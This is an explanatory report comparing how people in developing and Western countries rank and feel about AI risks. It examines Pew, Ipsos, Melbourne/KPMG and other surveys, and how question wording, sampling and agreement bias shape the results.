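# How publics and experts in developing countries rank AI risks

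## What does it mean to rank AI risks, and why compare countries?

Surveys of AI risk ask people how much they worry about harms AI might cause, such as scam calls in cloned voices, lost jobs, new weapons, or a system that nobody can switch off. Researchers can then rank these harms from most to least feared. They have built many such rankings for North America and Europe, but far fewer for the low- and middle-income countries where most people live. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the "Global South" as "starkly underrepresented" in it.

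The gap matters because a small set of governments has shaped most of the international agreements on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an expert advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, counted which states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN system, ranging from the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 to the ministerial declaration of the 2024 Seoul summit. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none. Those 118 are 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 members of the Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had joined at least one.

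The number is easy to read too much into. It records which governments had endorsed particular texts by 2024, and it leaves out UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and purely regional efforts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) repeats the figure more loosely, as 118 countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That wording was out of date within days, because in July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at 163 national delegations. If all of those were from UN members, at least 88 of the 118 countries must have sent one, though attending a two-day meeting is a much weaker form of involvement than helping to draft an agreement.

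The United Nations advisory body warned that without inclusive representation, policy agendas could "miss the concerns of portions of humanity". It based this warning on the count and on a poll of AI experts whose answers varied by region. It also listed topics that it thought the main initiatives had neglected because they lacked such representation, including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict.

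Fairness alone can justify wider representation, even if the people newly included would raise the same concerns as everyone else. The warning about missed concerns is also a prediction that their views would differ, which surveys can test. If people in Nairobi and Toronto rank AI risks in the same order, then excluding Nairobi is still unjust but probably has little effect on the agenda.

### Two expectations

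Many writers expect people in developing countries to rank AI risks very differently from people elsewhere, caring about everyday harms and worrying little that advanced AI will escape human control. Orembo (2026) gives a clear recent version of this view in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She argues that international safety work concentrates on "model risks", such as a powerful system deceiving people, helping to make a biological weapon or acting beyond human control. Many of the harms Africans meet are "deployment risks", which arise when an institution puts a system to use. Her examples are a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, a welfare system with no route of appeal, and a medical translation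 tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause all of these harms. Orembo considers the frontier concerns legitimate but argues that they receive a disproportionate share of attention.

Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries can already see AI displacing workers. Chinasa Okolo said in a Brookings (2025) webinar that AI safety narratives often put Western perspectives and technical risk ahead of broader social harms. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, Kenyan ambassador Philip Thigo wanted "safety" to cover environmental harm and bias, and Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission objected that developers evaluate most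 models only in English.

Orembo describes what happens to people, and the officials describe what they think safety policy should cover. None of this evidence comes from polls, which could miss some of these harms. A trader rejected by a credit-scoring model may never learn that AI was involved, let alone mention it to an interviewer.

The rival expectation is that people have much the same worries everywhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, reports that cybersecurity is consistently the top concern globally, with manipulation, privacy loss, job loss, system failure and the erosion of human rights close behind. The review takes that order from a single 2023 study by Gillespie and colleagues. Cybersecurity can also rank first on average across countries even when several of them rank it third. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines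 news coverage in 27 countries. Societal risks got the most attention. Existential risks, those that threaten humanity as a whole, came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. This ranking measures news coverage, which may not match what readers fear.

Still, the news study suggests that one country's ranking can mislead. If loss of control ranks low nearly everywhere, a low rank in Kenya doesn't set Kenya apart. To support the expectation of difference, we need to find both that people in developing countries rank loss of control low and that people in Western countries rank it higher.

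A ranking of people's worries does not show how dangerous each risk is, or what they ought to worry about. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that weak state institutions, reliance on cheap labour for export and recurring armed conflict leave many countries more exposed to very advanced AI than its makers are. The risks it covers include AI systems acting against human values, which could lead to catastrophes as severe as human extinction. It also observes that poverty and conflict already take up much of these countries' attention. If this is right, low concern about losing control of AI would reflect more urgent problems or a lack of information, and would be weak evidence of how serious the risk is.

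### The kinds of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, sorts risks by their cause: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" effects of wide deployment. That suits engineers and regulators. For comparing publics it cuts in awkward places, since it puts scams in one box with biological weapons and job loss in another. Four kinds fit the dispute better:

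- Everyday harms reach people in ordinary life. They include scams, misinformation, job loss and deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that pass for a real person or event).
- Large-scale misuse is the deliberate use of AI in war, terrorism, major cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Fraud against individuals is misuse too, but it belongs with the everyday harms.
- Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways people did not intend and cannot reliably stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a stricter bar: systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".
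- Harms from concentrated ownership or lack of access come from who owns AI and who has to go without it.

The last kind of risk can occur even when nothing goes wrong with an AI system. According to the United Nations scientific panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China held 15%, and all other countries held 10%. Those other countries may depend on foreign firms that can raise prices or withdraw service, and they may miss benefits that others enjoy. The United Nations advisory body included both problems in its list of economic risks, as "technological dependency" and "underuse of AI", along with the concentration of power. If a questionnaire asks only about what AI does to people, respondents can't report that their main worry is their country missing out on AI.

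The kinds of risk overlap, and survey wording often fits more than one. "Cybersecurity" could mean a stolen mobile-money password or an attack on the power grid. When it tops a poll, readers can't tell without the full question whether respondents were more concerned about everyday harms or large-scale misuse.

### Level and rank

Two quantities get mixed up constantly in this literature. The level of concern is how worried people say they are about a risk, as an average score or as the share who are worried. The rank is that risk's place in the order within one group, whatever the level. Suppose that people in two invented countries score three risks from 1 (not worried) to 5 (very worried):

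| | Fraud | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Country B | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

People in Country B worry exactly one point more about every risk than people in Country A, but both countries rank the risks in the same order. B's score for loss of control (3.2) is higher than A's score for fraud (3.0), so a newspaper could truthfully report that B fears runaway AI more than A fears fraud. That doesn't imply that B's delegates, given a say, would move loss of control up the agenda, because both countries rank it last.

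A government deciding whether to act on AI at all might reasonably consider its citizens' overall level of worry. But a difference in that level between countries doesn't support the claim that developing countries would put different risks first, because that claim is about how they rank the risks.

Ranks have a weakness too, because they don't show how far apart the scores are. If Country A's scores had been 3.00, 2.98 and 2.96, the order would be the same but would mean almost nothing, because a second survey the following week could easily reverse it.

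### Four ways of asking

Even among the same people, the "top risk" depends on the form of the question. Surveys of AI risk mostly use four forms.

Some surveys ask only about overall mood. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, includes the question "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?" Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). This doesn't produce a ranking of risks. The scale also treats risk and opportunity as opposites, so a person who expects both great benefits and serious harms may choose the middle, as may someone with no opinion. A country's answers can suggest little overall concern even when many people there dread being defrauded.

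Other surveys ask people to rate each item in turn, as the UN advisory body's expert poll did with 14 harms. Ratings show both how worried people are about each item and how the items rank. They also let people report being very worried about everything, as many are.

Choosing from a list forces a trade-off, which can change the order of the risks. Suppose 100 people rate the three risks from the table. All of them give fraud a 4. Forty-five give job loss a 5, thirty others give loss of control a 5, and every remaining score is a 2. Fraud has the highest average score at 4.0, followed by job loss at 3.35 and loss of control at 2.9. If the same people instead pick the single risk that worries them most, job loss gets 45 votes, loss of control 30 and fraud 25. Fraud falls from first to last because everyone worries about it a good deal, but few worry about it most.

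The way a question is asked seems to affect how experts rank AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, having them pick their three top concerns and rate severity. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th for severity. Question format is not the only possible cause, since experts could pick their top concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The two questions also measured different things. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, so experts may not worry most about the risks they judge most severe. Even the most common top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of the experts.

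When people choose their top risks from a list, the ranking can also depend on how the list divides them. If a pollster splits fraud into phishing, voice cloning and fake investment sites, each may get only a share of the votes fraud would have received. If people rate each risk instead, the average rating for each type of fraud could stay about the same as for fraud as a whole.

In the remaining format, people answer in their own words without prompts, so their answers show what comes to mind first. Someone who has never heard of loss of control over AI cannot name it, but might rate it as frightening if an interviewer described it. Researchers must then sort the replies into categories, and much of the ranking depends on how they do so, because "robots" might mean unemployment, killer drones or machines that disobey.

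Rankings from Kenya and Canada are comparable only when both groups answered the same question in the same form. Even then, the samples may represent different parts of each population, because online panels in poorer countries lean towards urban, educated people.

### Which countries

Here, "developing countries" means low- and middle-income countries, and "Western samples" means respondents in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to neither group because they are rich but not Western.

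Other authors group countries differently. WEOG includes Türkiye, a middle-income country, so a UN comparison of WEOG with everyone else differs slightly from a comparison by income. Abungu and colleagues define the "Global South" as a group of more than 130 countries that excludes China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. China is the hardest country to classify. The World Bank has long classed it as middle-income, but the United Nations panel counted 35 notable AI models from Chinese institutions in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world. Any average that includes China therefore combines one of the two leading producers of AI with countries that import nearly all of their AI.

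This report follows India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia throughout. They span South and Southeast Asia, East and West Africa and Latin America, four of them are among the most populous countries in the world, and large international surveys cover them more often than most developing countries. However, none of the five is a low-income country. All five also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, one of the seven initiatives in the UN count, so none is among the 118 absent states. India, Kenya and Brazil also took part in the G7 summit of June 2026 as partner countries (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The surveys therefore provide the least evidence on the states that the advisory body was most worried about leaving out.

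## Are people in developing countries less worried about AI overall?

In two of three large international surveys, people in developing countries were far more hopeful about AI than people in the West. The gap in worry is much smaller, and part of it depends on which Western countries are included. All three surveys measured general mood, so they can't show how people rank the risks.

### Concern weighed against excitement

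The strongest samples come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports its results from 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and five other countries, which lets a survey reach people who are rarely or never online. It interviewed people by phone in thirteen richer countries and used randomly recruited panels in Australia and the United States.

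Interviewers first described AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. They asked how much people had heard about it, then whether its increased use in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited.

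| % of adults, 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 43 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 | 49 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 35 |
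| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 |

Concern about AI does not closely follow income in these countries. Brazil's level of concern is similar to that of the United States and Italy, while India's is closest to that of South Korea, which is many times richer. Germans are about as likely to be mainly concerned as Kenyans and Indonesians.

The median share of people who are more concerned is still lower in the nine middle-income countries in the survey (31%) than in the eleven Western ones, counting Greece (39%). But the ranges overlap heavily, from 19% to 48% in the middle-income countries and from 29% to 50% in the Western ones. The median share who are more excited is only slightly higher in the middle-income countries, at 16% against 13%.

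Some of the gap in concern comes from people who gave no answer. A quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians chose none of the three options, compared with 1% of Americans. Excluding them raises the share who are more concerned from 19% to about 26% in India and from 24% to 30% in Nigeria, and narrows the gap between the two groups of countries from eight points to about six.

The question also measures only the balance between the two feelings. South Korea has the lowest share of mainly concerned people in the survey, but 61% of South Koreans said they felt both equally, and that answer doesn't show how strongly they felt either.

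### Excited and nervous at once

Ipsos, a polling company, avoids this problem by asking people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they agree that these make them excited. Between 20 March and 3 April 2026, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil but not Kenya or Nigeria. On average, 51% were excited and 50% were nervous.

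| % who agree, 2026 | Excited | Change since 2025 (points) | Nervous | Change since 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | – | 52 | – |
| Latin America | 56 | – | 47 | – |
| Europe | 39 | – | 50 | – |
| North America | 29 | – | 65 | – |
| India | 79 | not comparable | 63 | not comparable |
| Indonesia | 76 | −4 | 43 | 0 |
| Brazil | 52 | −5 | 41 | −5 |
| United States | 33 | −5 | 64 | 0 |
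| Germany | 37 | −8 | 41 | −5 |

The regions differ greatly in excitement, but only North America (here the United States and Canada) stands out in nervousness. Ipsos' own summary, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), describes people in Europe and North America as more likely to feel nervous. For Europe, this is true only in the sense that more people feel nervous than excited. The share of Europeans who feel nervous, 50%, is slightly lower than the share in Asia-Pacific.

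Regional averages also obscure the difference between richer and poorer countries, because "Asia-Pacific" includes Australia and New Zealand, where nervousness is among the highest in the world. Sorting the national figures by income makes the difference clearer. The survey covers twelve middle-income countries: Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey. On a simple average, 67% of people in these countries are excited and 49% are nervous, compared with 37% and 56% in the thirteen Western countries. The gap is about 30 points for excitement and about seven for nervousness.

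The seven-point gap between Western and middle-income countries comes entirely from the English-speaking countries. In Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Ireland and Britain, between 62% and 67% of people are nervous about AI. The other seven Western countries, all in continental Europe, average 48%, a point below the middle-income countries. Comparing Brazil and Indonesia with Canada would therefore suggest that developing countries are less worried about AI, while comparing them with Germany would show almost no difference.

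India shows why surveys should ask about hope and worry separately. It is the second most excited country in the survey and the fifth most nervous, just behind the United States. Since 79% of Indians are excited and 63% are nervous, at least 42% are both. Thailand is similar, with 77% excited and 61% nervous. In the United States the two shares add up to less than 100%, so the excited and the nervous could be entirely different people.

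Since 2025, excitement about AI has fallen a little in Brazil and Indonesia, and Brazilians have also become less nervous about it. The share of Indonesians who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 85% to 77%. That share fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos could compare between the two years. In Brazil the larger drop came earlier, from 64% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, and the figure has stayed close to that level. India's results can't be fairly compared with 2025 because Ipsos ran that year's Indian interviews on a separate platform, IndiaBus, according to a technical note reproduced by Agency Reporter. India's results also conflict between surveys in other ways.

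Brazil's ranking also varies between surveys. It is among the most worried countries when Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, but among the less nervous when Ipsos asks them to rate nervousness alone. The two surveys were conducted a year apart and reached different people, as Ipsos works mainly through an online platform.

### Trust in AI, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks

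The gaps are widest on questions about trust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 members of online research panels in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The countries include India, Nigeria and Brazil but not Kenya or Indonesia. Trust here means being willing to rely on an AI system's output or to give the system the information it needs to work.

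The team's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), divides the countries into advanced and emerging economies. In emerging economies, 57% of people are willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Half of people in emerging economies believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In advanced economies, 38% think the benefits are greater, 37% think the risks are, and 25% think the two are balanced. India is among the most hopeful countries. There, 76% of people are willing to trust AI and only 22% think its risks outweigh its benefits, according to the India snapshot published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025).

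Gillespie and colleagues find the hopeful pattern strongest and most consistent in six emerging economies: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The last two are wealthy oil producers. Including them doesn't invalidate the finding, but it makes the 18-point gap in trust an imperfect comparison of developing countries with the West.

The gap in trust remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, which amounts to comparing people of similar age and education in the two groups of countries. Without these controls, the gap might only reflect who was in the samples. Within countries, younger people and graduates trust AI more, so if the panels in emerging economies contained more of both, trust would look higher there even if nationality made no difference.

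That rules out a simple explanation, but only within the samples. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI data, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and more educated than Nigerians in general. If Nigerian graduates who join online panels are keener on technology than graduates who don't, adjusting for education wouldn't correct for that difference. Nor would it reveal what farmers without internet access think if the panel included none.

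### Why the mood might differ

Researchers most often suggest that people in poorer countries have more to gain economically from AI. Gillespie and colleagues propose that AI offers greater relative benefits in emerging economies, where it could speed up growth and improve living standards, and that this encourages people to trust it. They did not test this explanation.

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand and Indonesia, also tended to be those most likely to expect it to help their economies. The 2026 survey again found a strong correlation in the more excited countries. Expected economic benefit is the best-supported of the five explanations, but the evidence is indirect and weaker than it sounds. Both questions measure agreement with hopeful statements about AI, so anything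 that makes people in a country readier to agree with such statements would raise both results. The correlation also doesn't show whether people are excited because they expect growth or the reverse.

Ipsos also conjectures that many people see technology as a shortcut for fixing systems they consider broken. Its data give little support for this, since the belief that the economy is rigged correlates much less with the belief that AI will improve the economy.

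**Trust in government.** People may worry less if they expect their government to keep AI under control. Ipsos reports a correlation between nervousness about AI and confidence in government regulation in its 2025 survey, and identifies the United States as an outlier with low confidence and high nervousness. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in 2025, compared with 76% of Indonesians and 81% of Singaporeans. Singapore doesn't fit the explanation well, though, since 58% of its people were nervous about AI in both 2025 and 2026.

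Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate it (the correlation is about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This trust may help explain why Indians are less concerned than Brazilians, but it can't explain why middle-income countries as a group are less concerned than Western ones, because median trust is almost the same in both groups, at 54% and 55% respectively.

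Using AI regularly might make people more confident in it. Stanford HAI reports that in the Melbourne study, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI was similarly high in those five countries.

The researchers did measure this, but the measurement probably doesn't describe whole populations. In the same Stanford report, AI adoption across each country's population rises strongly with GDP per capita, the opposite of the workplace pattern. Pew's interviewers found that a third of Nigerian adults had never heard of AI. High use among the online, educated Nigerians in the Melbourne panel may well be real and may help explain why they trust AI, but it is weak evidence about Nigerians in general. Use also doesn't require trust, since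 Ipsos found that a large majority of people worldwide use AI tools even though they don't always trust them.

One possible explanation is that people in poorer countries worry less about AI because they know less about it. Poushter and colleagues find a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per capita and the share of its adults who have heard a lot about AI. That share is 47% in the United States, 22% in Brazil, 18% in Indonesia, 17% in Nigeria, 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

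Awareness is much more weakly linked to concern. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being mainly concerned is only about 0.36. Brazil and South Korea have nearly the same level of awareness, yet 48% of Brazilians are mainly concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. Within many countries, however, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to be mainly excited, while people with less education and those who go online less are more likely to be mainly concerned. If that pattern held as awareness spread, Kenyans would become less worried as they learned more, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

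Low awareness limits how much we can conclude from these answers. In Kenya, 48% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, but about 90% answered the question about their feelings. So roughly two in five Kenyan adults described their feelings about a technology they had not reported hearing of, and the proportion is similar in Indonesia. Many of them were probably reacting to the interviewer's one-sentence description, which mentions recognising speech and pictures and nothing alarming. Their answers are sincere but could change quickly after a bad experience or a frightening news story.

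Indonesians are among the most excited about AI in the Ipsos survey, and low awareness can't explain their enthusiasm, because 89% of them say they have a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share of any country. In Pew's survey, however, 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing at all about AI. A gap that large suggests that the two surveys reached very different parts of the country.

Most developing countries have younger populations than Western countries, and in much of the world young adults are less likely than older adults to be mainly concerned about AI. In Brazil, 32% of adults under 35 are mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 and over. If age were the main reason for the gap in concern between countries, the gap should be smaller among people of the same age.

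Having younger populations mostly doesn't explain why concern about AI is lower in developing countries. Poushter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in concern between younger and older adults in India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, although older people in some of these countries were less likely to answer, which could hide a modest difference. The gap in trust that Gillespie and colleagues found also remained after they controlled for age. In the Ipsos survey, people under 35 were the most nervous age group, at 52%, as well as the most excited, at 56%.

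Of the five explanations, age thus has the clearest evidence against it. Expected gains remain a plausible explanation, but no one has shown whether expecting gains makes people less worried or being less worried makes them expect gains. No survey here tested all five explanations on the same respondents, which would be necessary to measure how much each contributes.

### Hopeful people with particular fears

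People who are hopeful about AI overall may still fear particular harms, and the Melbourne study suggests that many do. Trust in AI differed by 18 points between emerging and advanced economies. But when Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific negative outcomes, including cybersecurity risks, misinformation, lost privacy and lost jobs, 79% of all respondents were concerned, and people's views and experiences were similar across countries. The researchers call these areas of universal concern. Their summary doesn't rank the harms by country, so it doesn't show whether people in different countries worry most about the same ones.

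## Are the differences between countries real or produced by the surveys?

Indians are among the least or the most worried people in the world about AI, depending on the poll. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), 19% are more concerned than excited, the second-lowest share of 25 countries. But in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, 40% of young Indians consider the dangers of AI "very serious", tied with young Americans for the highest share in 33 markets. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 45% of people in metropolitan India saw AI as a serious threat to society. In Ipsos (2025), 65% of Indians said AI products made them nervous, up 14 points from a year earlier, which Stanford HAI calls the sharpest rise of any country surveyed.

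If polls of one country can disagree this much, a gap between two countries may also come from the polls.

### Four polls of one country

| Survey | Who answered in India | What the percentage counts | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | Adults nationwide, face to face | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 19 | 49 |
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | Urban adults, mostly face to face | Agree that AI products make them nervous | 65 | 67 |
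| GlobeScan, July–August 2025 | Gen Z, online | Call AI's dangers a "very serious" global problem | 40 | 34 |
| Forrester | About 1,500 people in metropolitan areas | Believe AI poses a serious threat to society | 45 | 36 |

Australia appears in all four surveys, so it can serve as a baseline. Whether Indians appear more or less worried than Australians depends on the survey. They are 30 points less worried in Pew's survey and two points less in Ipsos', but six points more worried in GlobeScan's and nine points more in Forrester's.

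The four Indian results don't contradict each other. Among Indians who answered, Pew's figure is 26%. This excludes the 39% of Indian adults who felt equally concerned and excited. Counting them as worried raises the figure to 58% of all adults, or 78% of those who answered. So in this one survey, the "worried" share of Indians with an opinion can be anywhere from 26% to 78%, depending on how one counts people with mixed feelings. The other three surveys' results all fall within that range.

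Mixed feelings about AI affect answers to the other questions differently. GlobeScan listed possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and asked whether each was very, somewhat, not very or not at all serious. Someone who loves using AI can still answer "very serious", because the question assumes that AI has dangers and gives respondents no way to express excitement. GlobeScan also asked about the world, and Forrester about society, while Pew and Ipsos asked how AI makes respondents feel, which people treat as a separate matter.

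The samples also differ. About 95% of the metropolitan Indians Forrester surveyed said they knew about AI, while only 46% of the Indians Pew surveyed had heard even a little about it. It isn't clear in which direction this shifts the results. Forrester found more concern about biased AI among people who knew more about the technology, but Poushter and colleagues found that concern generally outweighs excitement among people with less education. Wording alone can account for the whole spread in results. How much the samples add is unclear, and Outlook Business doesn't report Forrester's exact question or how Forrester recruited people.

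GlobeScan's national figures for Gen Z (roughly, people born after 1996) are also imprecise. GlobeScan interviewed 31,960 people of all ages, or about 970 per market. If a quarter of them were Gen Z, each national figure rests on about 240 people and could be off by six points either way by chance. On that assumption, the gap between India's 40% and Kenya's 34% could be due to chance, but Brazil's 23% is clearly lower than India's figure.

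The inconsistency extends beyond India. Across the 22 countries that both Pew and GlobeScan surveyed, the correlation between their measures of concern is about zero, so a country's rank in one survey is almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. Italy ties for the highest concern in Pew's survey, at 50%, but is close to the bottom in GlobeScan's, at 13%. Brazil is near the top in Pew's survey and in the lower half of GlobeScan's. Some of this mismatch must come from age, since GlobeScan's figures cover only the young and older Brazilians are much more concerned than younger ones.

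A few countries rank similarly across surveys. The United States and Australia are near the top in Pew's, GlobeScan's and Ipsos' 2025 surveys, and Japan is in the bottom third of all three. The rankings of India, Brazil and Indonesia vary a lot between surveys.

### The 14-point rise

Changes in question wording or sample design can't explain the rise in nervousness. Ipsos asked the same question each year. Ipsos (2024) interviewed about 1,800 Indians face to face and 400 online, all from urban households in social classes A, B and C, and kept that design in 2025. MediaNews4U gives the same split between face-to-face and online interviews for 2023.

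| % of Indians who agree (Ipsos) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 58 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| AI products make me excited | 66 | 63 | 65 | 79 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 65 | 62 | 67 | 80 |
| I have a good understanding of AI | 64 | 64 | 67 | 82 |

The starting year matters, though. Nervousness had dipped in 2024, so the rise since 2023 is only seven points.

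Part of the 14-point rise in nervousness in India may also come from fewer people giving a neutral answer. In 2024, 18% of Indians neither agreed nor disagreed that AI made them nervous, twice the average for all countries. In 2025, about 10% did. That drop could account for up to eight of the 14 points, if everyone who stopped answering neutrally said they were nervous. Among Indians who took a side, nervousness rose from 62% to 72%. Excitement fell from 76% to 71% on the same basis, although Stanford HAI reports a two-point rise.

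So urban Indians probably did become warier of AI that year, though by closer to ten points than 14. Even that estimate assumes that respondents believed the statements they agreed with.

### The habit of agreeing

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, because they are polite, are in a hurry or have no view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and it is stronger in some countries than in others.

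The 2025 Ipsos data contain a strong hint that Indians' answers partly reflect how they respond to surveys rather than what they think about AI. Between 65% and 67% of Indians agreed with each of ten very different statements, including that AI products make them nervous, that AI products excite them, that companies should disclose their use of AI, that the government can be trusted to regulate it, and that other people can be trusted not to discriminate. Among Americans, agreement with the same ten statements ranged from 31% to 79%.

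It seems likelier that a large part of the Indian sample agreed with most of the statements than that different people agreed with each one for good reasons and all ten totals matched by chance. In 2024, seven of the ten statements drew between 60% and 64% agreement in India, while only 51% of respondents said they were nervous. The 14-point rise brought nervousness up to the level of agreement with the other statements, so some of it may reflect a change in how people answered rather than in how they felt.

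Agreement bias doesn't explain the results in every developing country. Indonesians' agreement with the same ten statements ranged from 43% for the statement that AI makes them nervous to 91% for the statements that they have a good understanding of AI and that companies should disclose their use of it. People who agreed out of habit would have agreed with all ten at more similar rates.

Pollsters can avoid the problem by making people choose between hope and worry, but people may refuse to choose. Gallup, an American polling company, tested such a question while preparing its 2026 World Poll, which measures attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe how local interviewers explored the way 48 people in India, Colombia, South Africa and the United Kingdom understood each draft question. When asked whether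 AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to pick. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant had few personal worries but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers.

Gallup replaced the draft question with separate yes-or-no items on whether AI makes people happy, sad, worried and so on. These capture mixed feelings much better. But people who tend to agree with statements may also tend to say yes, so the final version is probably more prone to agreement bias than the draft.

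### Who gets into the sample

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In a typical face-to-face survey, the pollster draws towns and villages at random, then households within them, then one adult per household. Phone surveys can work on the same principle. In Canada, Pew Research Center (2025) made up to five calls to complete an interview and corrected the results for each person's chance of selection. It reached 1,024 people, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

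An online panel consists of people who have agreed to take surveys on the internet. Pollsters weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the census on traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting can't supply the views of people the panel never reaches. Suppose 40% of a country's adults are online, and 60% of them are nervous about AI, compared with 30% of those offline. The national figure is 42%, but an online panel will produce a figure of about 60%. A larger panel will make that figure look more precise without correcting it.

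In 2025 Ipsos considered its samples in the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and a dozen or so other countries representative of adults under 75. It described its samples in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and several other countries as "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent than the general population", so those results are best read as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. It said its Indian sample represented "a large subset of its urban population". A chart that puts Indonesia next to Germany therefore compares connected Indonesians with Germans in general, which headlines usually don't mention.

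India's 2026 results show how much the choice of sample can matter. Ipsos dropped the face-to-face interviews that year and interviewed 1,000 people online. Ipsos (2026) describes them as "affluent Indian online consumers" from "NCCS A", the top tier of the classification that Indian market researchers use for households. In *On World Environment Day, 71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental*, a press release from Ipsos (2026), the head of its Indian business says that the views are those of a higher socio-economic class and "urban centric", although the title refers only to "Indians".

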